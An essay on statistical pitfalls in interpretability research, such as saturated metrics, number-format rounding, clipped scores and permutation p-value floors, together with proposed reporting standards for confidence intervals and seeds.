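With 50 successes in 50 trials, the exact 95% interval is about [0.93, 1]. The Wilson interval is almost the same, starting at n/(n + 1.96²) = 50/53.84 ≈ 0.929. With no successes in 50 trials, both intervals are about [0, 0.07]. The exact method guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate, but its intervals are usually a little wider than Wilson's. The Wilson interval's coverage can fall slightly below 95% for some rates.

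If n independent trials include no failures, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper limit of 3/n on the failure rate, because solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 gives q ≈ 3.0/n. For 50 trials, the limit is 6%. The upper limit of the exact two-sided interval is about 7%, because half of its 5% error is assigned to the lower end. To show that a method fails less than 1% of the time, a researcher needs about 300 prompts without a failure.

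The same problem occurs in a milder form when results are just below the ceiling. With 49 successes in 50 trials, the percentile bootstrap interval is [0.94, 1], while the exact interval starts at 0.89.

A ceiling also hides differences between runs. Suppose a researcher trains three models, and the intervention works on 99%, 99.5% and 99.9% of prompts. It fails ten times as often in the first model as in the third. If the researcher tests each model on 50 fresh prompts, all three will score 50 out of 50 about 45% of the time, and a t interval across the runs will then have zero width.

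### Probabilities that round to 1

Computers store most numbers as a power of two multiplied by a fraction with a limited number of bits. BF16 (bfloat16) stores 7 fraction bits and FP32 (float32) stores 23. Between one power of two and the next, BF16 has 2⁷ = 128 evenly spaced values, while FP32 has about 8.4 million. The spacing doubles at each power of two, so large numbers are further apart than small ones.

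Between 0.5 and 1, BF16 values are 0.0039 apart. The largest value below 1 is 0.9961, so any probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1. If a model chooses between two tokens whose logits differ by d, the probability of the favoured token is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). This rounds to 1 in BF16 when d is above about 6.2, and in FP32 when d is above about 17.3.

The table shows two runs of a name task in which only two names are possible.

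| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the right name | 20 | 20 |
| Logit of the wrong name | 13 | 11 |
| Logit difference | 7 | 9 |
| Probability of the right name, FP32 | 0.99909 | 0.99988 |
| Probability of the right name, BF16 | 1 | 1 |

The wrong name is about seven times as likely in run A as in run B, but the right name has the same BF16 probability in both. The logit difference separates the two runs because it spreads out confident predictions, whose probabilities all fall in a small range just below 1. The BF16 probability of the wrong name would also separate them, since BF16 values are very close together near zero.

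Logits can also lose information. Between 16 and 32, BF16 values are 0.125 apart, so if an intervention lowers a logit from 20 to 19.95, the stored value is still 20. The researcher has to compute the logits themselves in FP32, where values in this range are about 0.000002 apart, because subtracting two BF16 logits in FP32 doesn't restore the lost digits.

Rounding hides a small effect on some prompts but not others. Before rounding, a logit can lie anywhere between two adjacent BF16 values. If these are 0.125 apart, lowering the logit by 0.05 changes its rounded value on about 40% of prompts. The measured effect on each prompt is either 0 or 0.125, and the average over many prompts can be close to 0.05. With only a few prompts, the measured effect may be zero on all of them.

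Larger logits would lose much more precision, because BF16 values between 1,024 and 2,048 are 8 apart. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so adding 1,100 to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged in exact arithmetic. In BF16, however, a gap of 0.8 between the two highest logits would then round to zero about nine times in ten.

### Measured effects of precision

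Exact agreement between low-precision runs is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) measured the small differences between runs in three number formats. About half of the differences were exactly zero in BF16 and FP16, because rounding removed anything much smaller than one step. In FP32, only 5% were zero. The nonzero differences were larger in the coarser formats, and were typically eight times as large in BF16 as in FP16, as one would expect from FP16's three extra fraction bits.

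Rounding can also exaggerate the effect of an intervention. *Where to Approximate* (2026) describes experiments that perturbed the activations of vision models and measured how much of each perturbation survived later in the computation. The researchers ran them in BF16, then repeated them in FP32 with the same scenes and perturbations. For perturbations with a relative size below 1%, the surviving share in FP32 was typically only 35% of the share in BF16. For perturbations of 5% or more, it was 98%.

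The likely reason is that perturbing an activation changes the rounding at many later steps, and these rounding differences add to the measured effect. Repeating the unperturbed run would not reveal this, because it gives exactly the same result each time. The same could happen when someone patches a language model with an activation very similar to the original.

Gradients can be even more sensitive to number format. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) compares BF16 and FP32 gradients in the language model Gemma 4. On text prompts of about 2,260 tokens, the cosine similarity between the two in the lowest 12 layers of the 12B version ranged from −0.47 to +0.36, with a median of −0.13. At about 730 tokens, the median was 0.48. Edge attribution patching multiplies activation changes by such gradients, so in BF16 its scores for the early layers could be mostly noise on long prompts. This is probably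 much less of a problem for the short sentences in standard circuit tasks.

FP32 gives an accurate gradient in this case, but that gradient may still predict the effect of patching poorly. Noise of about 0.01% in the activations changed most of the gradients in the study, though those for long text prompts changed less. A gradient that changes so quickly describes only the effect of tiny changes to the activations, and patching often makes large ones.

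Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained SAEs on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B with eleven combinations of number formats. Storing the weights and multiplying matrices in low precision did essentially no damage. Storing the optimizer's running averages in low precision caused damage, but mainly on rare, unusually large inputs, so an average over all tokens could easily have missed it. Goodfire could tell the combinations apart by their reconstruction error on a class of tokens it had kept out of the training data.

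### An infinite KL divergence

Rounding at the bottom of the scale caused the numerical problems that led Wu and colleagues to leave KL divergence out of their main results. This metric compares the full model's probabilities pᵢ with the circuit's probabilities qᵢ over the whole vocabulary:

KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

If qᵢ is zero for any token to which the full model assigns a nonzero probability, the sum is infinite. In theory, the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, never gives exactly zero. But FP32 cannot represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so a token whose logit is more than roughly 100 below the highest gets a probability of zero. Wu and colleagues observed infinite values in Pythia 160M. They also found exact zeros in FP64, a 64-bit format in which the logit gap has to be over 700.

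One infinite score makes the average over all prompts infinite. Leaving out the affected prompts would bias the average downwards, because they may be the ones where the circuit differs most from the model. It is better to compute the log-probabilities directly from the logits zᵢ:

log qᵢ = zᵢ − log Σ exp(zⱼ).

This stays finite even when qᵢ would round to zero, and standard software includes a function for it. Wu and colleagues instead reported differences in logits or probabilities, and stated that their KL experiments gave no qualitatively different results. The probability difference, which they used for the verb and year tasks, cannot exceed 1, so it would saturate in a model that is nearly certain of its answers.

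### Clipped scores and p-value floors

Some limits come from the analysis code. A circuit's recovery can be above 100% or below zero, and researchers sometimes clip such values to 100% or 0%. If three training runs have recoveries of 104%, 118% and 131%, clipping turns all of them into 100% and the confidence interval into [100%, 100%]. Clipping can also bias an average. If three prompts have recoveries of 60%, 100% and 140%, clipping lowers their mean from 100% to 87%.

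Permutation tests, which compare the real data with random shuffles of the labels, have the same lower limit on their p-values as the earlier tests against random networks. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. A result slightly better than every shuffle gets the same p-value as one far better than all of them.

The smallest p-value a permutation test can give may be too large for any result to reach significance when a paper tests many hypotheses. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. Testing six attention heads raises it to 0.06 after correction, so no head can pass at the 5% level, however strong its effect.

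Coarse categories can saturate too, as with Mahale's large random circuits, which could lead to only one claim.

### Dashes in place of intervals

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) had to deal with several of these limits in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave Pythia 410M long sequences of letters and measured its preference between two answer words as a logit difference. They then looked for small sets of attention heads that explained why the preference changed when the number of Bs among 200 Bs and Cs rose from 50 to 150.

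The prompts used four orderings of the letters. Three of them, such as all Bs before all Cs, allow only one prompt for each count, so the 96 evaluation prompts per count were identical. The fourth shuffles the letters, which allows many different prompts.

Li and colleagues first ran the study in BF16 with five seeds and reported the effect as 1.965 ± 0.000 for one fixed ordering and 3.184 ± 0.097 for the shuffled ordering. In a later FP32 study, they printed a dash instead of an interval for the fixed orderings and explained that it "does not denote zero uncertainty". In that study, their method of choosing heads beat a simpler one by 0.031 when Bs and Cs alternated and by 0.039 when they were shuffled. Only the shuffled result has an interval, from 0.015 to 0.065, obtained by resampling distinct shuffles. The alternating result is about as large, but it comes from one pair of prompts, so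 how much it would change with others is unknown. The dash makes this clear, whereas readers could mistake "± 0.000" for great precision.

Comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of precision, because their prompts and controls also differed. Li and colleagues therefore keep the results separate and don't treat measurements from different hardware or number formats as repetitions of one experiment. They also switched off TF32, a graphics processor setting that speeds up FP32 calculations by keeping only 10 fraction bits when multiplying. A researcher who leaves it on may think an experiment ran in full FP32 when it did not.

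They left their scores unclipped. If Δ is the full effect of changing the letter counts and Γ is the effect that patching reproduces, their score for patching in one direction is

match = 1 − |Δ − Γ|/|Δ|.

A perfect match scores 1, and patching that does nothing scores 0. Heads selected for one ordering and used on another scored between −0.84 and 0.89, averaged over both directions. Clipping at zero would have made the worst case look as if patching had no effect. Even an unclipped negative score is ambiguous, because Γ = −0.84Δ and Γ = 2.84Δ both score −0.84. Patching reverses the effect in the first case and greatly overshoots it in the second, so readers need the raw effect as well.

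For the shuffled ordering, Li and colleagues also ran a permutation test. They randomly swapped the labels of high-count and low-count prompts 99 times, repeating the whole selection of heads each time. No swap did as well as the real labels, so they report p = 0.01 and note that this is the lowest value the test could give. They also give an exact interval for how often random swaps would do at least as well as the real labels with unlimited swaps. It runs from 0 to 1 − 0.025^(1/99), or 3.7%, by the same calculation as for 50 successes in 50 trials. This interval covers only the uncertainty from using 99 swaps, not the size of the effect.

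Some results in the FP32 study are missing because the denominator of a ratio was too small. Li and colleagues tested whether heads selected on letter sequences also matter for ordinary sentences. They took the effect of these heads and that of heads selected on the sentences themselves, subtracted the effect of random heads from both, and divided the first by the second. They gave no ratio when the denominator was close to zero, and no interval when this happened in more than 5% of the bootstrap resamples. For GPT-2, they could give ratios for nine of 12 conditions and intervals for six. The average ratio of 0.44 covers only those nine conditions, which may not be typical of all 12.

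Li and colleagues' main result comes from the BF16 study. Removing eight heads selected on letter sequences lowered the model's accuracy on questions in ordinary English by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads. They acknowledge that this study lacks the bootstrap intervals their own criteria required.

### Remedies and their costs

Some remedies give a better answer to the original question, while others replace it with a different one.

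| Remedy | Main cost | Does it change the question? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact or Wilson interval | A wider interval | No |
| Log-probabilities computed from logits | Almost none | No |
| Unclipped scores | A few extreme prompts can dominate the average | No, unless the clipping was part of the definition |
| More permutations | Compute grows in proportion | No |
| FP32 | More memory and time | Only if the claim is about a model that runs in BF16 |
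| Logit difference instead of accuracy | Harder to interpret | Yes |
| Harder prompts | Writing and checking them | Yes |

FP32 takes twice as much memory per number as a 16-bit format, and the calculations are slower. For circuit discovery, *PAHQ* (2025) keeps only the critical attention heads in high precision, which reduced the running time of a standard algorithm by about 80% and its memory use by about 30%, with a slight loss of performance. This suggests that high precision throughout takes about five times as long, which is manageable for GPT-2 small but could be a serious obstacle for a large model. As a compromise, researchers can run the model in BF16 and compute only the final logits and the metric in FP32, which takes less time and memory. This prevents probabilities from rounding to 1 but doesn't remove errors from earlier layers.

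If a company runs its model in BF16, the FP32 version is a slightly different model. A safety team studying the deployed system should check that its main findings also hold in BF16, even if it does most of its analysis in FP32.

Replacing accuracy with the logit difference needs no extra computation, since the model has already produced the logits. But accuracy measures how often an intervention changes the answer, while the logit difference measures how much it changes the gap between the logits of two answers. If patching lowers the logit difference from 5 to 1 on every prompt, the top answer stays the same and accuracy remains at 100%. The logit difference is therefore better for finding which components contribute to the behaviour, but accuracy with an exact confidence interval is better for testing whether an intervention changes what the model does.

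Researchers can move a metric away from its ceiling, without changing the metric, by using harder prompts. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the model read 16 reports and judged which of two states most of them supported. Its accuracy was 86% when the reports were unanimous and 65% when they were split ten to six. An intervention has more room to raise accuracy on the closer cases, but less room to lower it before the model reaches the 50% expected from guessing. A result on the closer cases also may not hold for the easier ones, because a head that matters when the evidence is close may hardly matter when it is one-sided. Researchers should choose the harder prompts by a rule set in advance, such as the split between reports. If they instead collect prompts on which the model failed, its accuracy will be low because of how the prompts were chosen.

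## What a paper should report

Readers can allow for a saturated metric or an inert seed (one that changes nothing relevant) only if the paper includes enough information for them to recognise it. Several existing or proposed standards cover part of that information, but none covers everything that can go wrong with an error bar.

### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, asks authors to complete a checklist with each paper. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, describes how NeurIPS expanded its question about error bars. In 2023, NeurIPS asked whether authors had reported error bars, for example "with respect to the random seed after running experiments multiple times". In 2024, it added that authors should state which factors of variability the error bars capture, how they calculated them and what they assumed. The NeurIPS (2026) paper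 template still has a place for the checklist.

A researcher could satisfy the 2023 wording by running a deterministic analysis three times with three seeds. The 2024 wording is better because someone who has to name the source of variation may notice that there isn't one. But a researcher who wrongly believes that the seed matters will write "random seed", and the question won't reveal the mistake.

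The checklist makes intervals based on three seeds easier to spot but doesn't prevent them. If a paper reports that it used 1.96 standard errors and assumed normal data, readers who know about the t distribution can widen the interval themselves. The checklist doesn't cover how many scores lie at the limit of their scale, so a paper could still report 50 successes in 50 trials with a zero-width interval.

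McGill University's *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* calls for the exact number of training and evaluation runs and a description of the computing infrastructure. Interpretability papers would be clearer if they reported the two counts separately, since "3 seeds" often means one training run and three evaluations.

### Which assumptions matter

A statement of assumptions is most useful if it covers those that would invalidate the confidence interval if they were false. In interpretability, the most important is usually independence. Tokens from the same response are not independent, and neither are prompts that share a template. For token-level data, researchers can account for this by using the number of responses as n. They can also keep all the tokens of a response on the same side of the train-test split, since a probe trained and tested on the same responses can score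 well just by learning features specific to those responses.

Normality matters less for an average over hundreds of independent prompts, because such averages are close to normal even when single scores are not. Correlations are an exception. Suppose two measurements are unrelated, but on one prompt in ten both have three times their usual standard deviation. The standard 95% interval for their correlation, which assumes normal data, then contains the true value of zero only about 76% of the time, and adding prompts doesn't improve this. Bootstrapping the prompts largely fixes it if there are enough prompts.

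Exact p-values are also more informative than "p < 0.05". If a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level, only about a quarter of its significant results will have p-values above 0.01. A paper in which most p-values fall between 0.01 and 0.05 therefore probably contains weak evidence or selectively reported results. Running more prompts often takes little compute and can settle the question.

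### Standards written for interpretability

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a procedure called Predict–Intervene–Validate. The researcher first derives a prediction from the supposed mechanism, registers it, and tests it on models that were not used to develop it. The researcher then intervenes on the mechanism at different strengths, with controls. Finally, without adjusting any settings, the researcher tests whether the claim holds under new conditions.

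Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, small networks that read a sequence one step at a time. Blind predictions on 300 fresh models had an AUROC of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed thresholds that Bugaud registered in advance.

A seed that has no effect could not pass this procedure, because the test requires new models. Bugaud also uses power calculations to choose sample sizes, which would rule out a sample of only three models unless the effect were very large. Varying an intervention's strength could reveal a saturated metric, because the score would stop rising as the intervention got stronger.

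Bugaud reports success in 393 of 393 interventions and 160 of 160 transfer tests. The p-values, below 10⁻⁴² and 10⁻⁷¹, make chance an implausible explanation, but they don't measure how often the method might fail. If the trials were independent, the exact 95% confidence intervals for the success rates would start at 99.1% and 97.7%.

The procedure suits claims about a population of models that take little compute to train. It is less useful to someone studying one large language model, who has no fresh models to test.

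*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) argues that outside auditors should be able to certify findings before anyone relies on them in medicine or other risky settings. It cites two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods that made them impossible to compare. The paper mainly proposes an online platform where researchers would post replications and criticisms and gradually agree on guidelines. It does not aim to give specific guidelines, but its appendix describes what an audit could look like.

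In their imaginary example, a study claims to have found the components that let a model recognise a possible heart attack from a short description. The auditors record the model checkpoint, the seeds, the hardware, the code version and the evaluation set, then repeat the main results with fresh seeds and equivalent prompts. If the seed had no effect, fresh seeds alone would reproduce the same numbers, but the new prompts could still change them.

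The study fails because it measured only the probability of the word "urgent". When the auditors recompute the results as logit differences between "urgent" and a non-urgent answer, several components have little effect or the opposite effect. This can happen because the model also gives some probability to other words. If patching raises "urgent" from 30% to 40% and "non-urgent" from 30% to 45%, the study's metric improves even though the model now gives the wrong answer a higher probability. The same check could also reveal probabilities that had rounded to 1. The audit steps don't include a method for calculating an interval from a few seeds.

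Asiaee's framework, which defines every score as an average over stated inputs and interventions, goes furthest on the interval itself. The simplest version requires independent draws and scores between 0 and 1. With n draws, the 95% interval extends

√(ln(40)/(2n))

on either side of the mean. This formula assumes the largest possible spread and doesn't estimate it from the data, so it can't collapse when the scores happen to agree. With three draws, it gives ±78 percentage points, which makes it obvious how little three numbers can show.

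Asiaee clips recovery scores to the range from 0 to 100%, which hides any overshoot. Asiaee considers this often acceptable, because extreme scores can come from interventions that push the model into unnatural states. If a paper reports the share of scores it clipped, readers can judge whether clipping matters in that study.

| Standard | Would it catch an inert seed? | A misleading three-seed interval? | A saturated metric? |
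|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Only if the authors check what the seed does | It discloses the method but sets no minimum | No |
| Bugaud | Yes, for claims about new models | Yes, through the sample sizes | Probably, if the intervention's strength varies |
| Lan and colleagues | Probably, because the prompts also change | No | Often, through the second metric |
| Asiaee | Yes, if the draws are really independent | Yes | It prevents zero width, but clipping can still hide differences |

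### A standard error left out on purpose

Sometimes the best way to report a quantity is to say that the study cannot estimate it. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) did this in *Nudgeability*, which studies how language models respond to expressions of confidence. They stopped a model at the end of its reasoning, inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer", and let it continue. The model could then answer the question itself or call a tool for help. They measured how much more often it called the tool after the sentence expressing doubt.

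Saxena and Upadhyay ran their main experiments with greedy decoding on about 1,000 problems for each open-weight model and task. They computed confidence intervals by bootstrapping over the problems, and stated that these intervals do not cover variation across model checkpoints, serving systems or decoding seeds. To check that greedy decoding was not responsible for their finding that doubt increased tool use, they repeated the experiment with random sampling for three models on two tasks, using 100 problems and three seeds. The increase appeared in all 18 combinations of model, task and seed.

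One paper gave the result for every seed but no standard error between seeds, because its three seeds were chosen to test the direction of the effect, not to estimate its variance. One model's tool use on reading-comprehension questions rose by 5.0, 6.0 and 1.0 percentage points across the three seeds. A t interval from these numbers would run from −2.6 to 10.6 points, which includes zero even though tool use rose with every seed. The paper's reported interval, from 1.7 to 6.7 points, comes from resampling problems and keeping all three seeds' results for each sampled problem.

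That interval also covers the randomness of the sampling. The program set the random draws for each problem separately, using both the seed and the problem's number, so the draws for different problems were effectively independent. No seed could make all the answers in a run unusually good or bad together. A standard error calculated from the three averages would mostly have measured the same randomness, much less precisely.

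Readers can also see from the individual values that a second result was less stable, and that the direction of the main effect is much better established. Saxena and Upadhyay measured how often a changed decision was right, meaning that the model called the tool for a problem it couldn't solve alone or answered one it could. For one model on yes/no questions, this share was 67%, 64% and 41% with the three seeds, and 36% with greedy decoding. They suggest that the share varied partly because few decisions changed in samples of 100 problems.

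### A minimum report

The following list draws on these standards and on the ways narrow intervals mislead. No conference requires it in this form.

| What to state | What it helps readers detect |
|---|---|
| What the seed controls | An inert seed, or one that affects only a minor step |
| What the researchers redrew and what they held fixed | An interval that is too narrow for the claim |
| The number of independent units | Repeated rows, or prompts that share a template |
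| Every seed's result, if there are ten or fewer | Outliers, clusters and selective reporting of the best seed |
| How they calculated the interval | A multiplier that is too small, or a bootstrap of three values |
| Number format, hardware and batch size | Results that repeat only on one setup |
| The share of observations at a limit | Ceilings, clipping and rounding |
| "Not estimated" where they did not measure a source of variation | A "± 0" that looks like great precision |

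The first two items are the most important because readers need them to interpret the other numbers. For the first, a sentence such as "The seed sets the probe's starting weights" is enough. The second can also be covered in one sentence. Carmichael, for example, stated that an interval covered only variation from the probe's initialisation.

A paper should report the number of units of the kind its claim is about. A paper that tests 600 prompts from 15 templates should give both numbers. A paper that trains three SAEs and measures 1,000 features in each has only three training runs.

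A paper with ten or fewer runs should report the result of each one. The cut-off is arbitrary, but ten numbers fit on one line. Readers can use them to calculate a t interval, notice that the results fall into two clusters, or combine the runs with those of a later study, none of which is possible with only a mean and an unlabelled "±".

The share of values at a limit should include clipped scores, probabilities that rounded to exactly 0 or 1, and effects that rounded to exactly zero. For a success-or-failure outcome, the counts are enough, so "50 of 50" is better than "100%".

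A paper should name each source of variation that the researchers did not estimate and mark it "not estimated". Readers who see "Variation across training runs: not estimated" know that the claim covers one trained model. A bare dash could mean that the researchers did not measure the variation, that the calculation failed, or that they considered the variation unimportant.

### The 87% result, rewritten

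The example "patching recovers 87% of the behaviour, 95% CI [87%, 87%], 3 seeds" contains almost none of this information. Suppose, as before, that the 87% is the share of 200 fixed prompts on which patching produced the intended answer, and that the researcher used greedy decoding and found that the seed had no effect. The result could then read:

> Patching produced the intended answer on 174 of 200 prompts (87%; 95% Wilson interval over prompts, 82% to 91%). We tested one trained model with one analysis. The seed controlled no step that affects the result, so we count the three identical runs as one. We did not estimate variation across training runs or analysis choices. The number format, hardware, batch size and number of templates are (to be filled in).

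The last sentence is incomplete because only the researcher can supply the details missing from the original line. If the 200 prompts came from a few templates, the interval would also have to change.

An abstract has less space, but it can still report "87% of 200 prompts (95% CI 82% to 91% over prompts, one model)", which is hardly longer than the original. This version leaves out the three seeds because they added no information.

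The 87% might instead be the average of 200 recovery scores, as the word "recovers" suggests, in which case the Wilson interval would not apply. The researcher could calculate an interval from the spread of the scores, but readers couldn't, because the original line doesn't include it. If the scores had been clipped to between 0 and 100%, a reader who knew the number of prompts could still use Asiaee's simple formula, which gives ±9.6 points, or 77% to 97%. This interval is probably much wider than necessary, because the formula assumes the worst case. Readers could calculate a better one if the paper reported the standard deviation across prompts.

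### Objections

Most items in the minimum report need no new runs, because the researcher only has to write down what happened. An interval over prompts can use scores that the experiment has already produced. For items that do need new runs, researchers may not have enough compute, which NeurIPS (2022) accepts as a reason for leaving out error bars.

Even when researchers need more data, testing one circuit on more prompts can take little compute. Asiaee tested a circuit of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small for the name task. With a confidence interval that adapts to the observed spread, 102 samples were enough to establish an average recovery of at least 90%, and 357 were enough to establish at least 95%. The simple worst-case method needed 1,875 samples for the first claim and could not establish the second with 2,000.

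Researchers who can't afford to retrain a large model can report seed variance as "not estimated" and limit the claim to the model they tested. When they can afford some retraining, *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) argues that a pilot can predict how much data a claim will need. Researchers could then register the claim and the budget before the main experiment, as in a clinical trial, though a pilot with only three seeds would be a poor basis for this.

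Another objection is that standards depend on arbitrary thresholds. A circuit with an average overlap of 0.79 is not meaningfully worse than one with 0.81, but only the second would meet the proposed threshold of 0.8. Lan and colleagues respond that guidelines should be minimal and that the community should remove rules nobody can justify. For steering, they would ask whether the tests represent real use rather than impose one cut-off for every task.

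The minimum report largely avoids this problem because it specifies what to report without setting a pass mark. Researchers may still want a threshold for their own study, and choosing it in advance is useful even if the exact value is arbitrary. Without registered thresholds, Bugaud could more easily have found reasons to keep some of the 13 hypotheses that failed.

The objection about rote answers is harder to dismiss, because it is easy to answer "yes" on a checklist without much thought. Recht thinks it is reasonable to ask whether a result is stable, since some methods give much the same result every time and others vary widely. But he calls the later additions to the NeurIPS checklist "statistics creep". Lan and colleagues, who support guidelines, also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

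It helps to ask for facts that anyone with the code can check, such as "the seed selects the prompts," instead of yes-or-no questions that are easy to answer, such as "Did you report error bars?" An experiment script could also fill in part of the report by recording the number format, hardware and batch size, counting the scores at a limit, and comparing the selected prompts between seeds. Lan and colleagues recommend recording results in a structured format so that auditors can recompute them.

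A reviewer still has to compare the claim with the interval, because a script can't determine whether the claim is about one model or about language models in general. The report makes this comparison possible, but a careless reviewer can skip it.

### A cheaper tier for exploratory work

Much interpretability research starts with someone looking through hundreds of attention heads or features for anything interesting. Requiring a full report for each one would slow this work for little benefit. Lan and colleagues agree that a new field benefits from a flexible start, though they think interpretability now has enough experience to begin developing standards.

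A paper should label an exploratory result as exploratory and can leave out the confidence interval. It would be enough to report how many independent units the researcher tested, what stayed fixed, and how many components or settings the researcher tried before choosing the one reported. Leaving out the interval takes less work and is often more accurate, because an ordinary interval doesn't account for that choice.

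Researchers should give the full report for any result that appears in the abstract or supports a decision, such as whether a model is safe to release. For these results, they should calculate the interval only from prompts they did not use in the search.

As with seeds, researchers should fix the number of new prompts in advance. Someone who runs a standard test at the 5% level after every prompt, and stops at the first significant result, will find a nonexistent effect about 37% of the time within 100 prompts. Asiaee offers intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks them. They are wider than ordinary intervals for the same number of prompts, but they let a researcher continue an exploratory study without fixing its size in advance.
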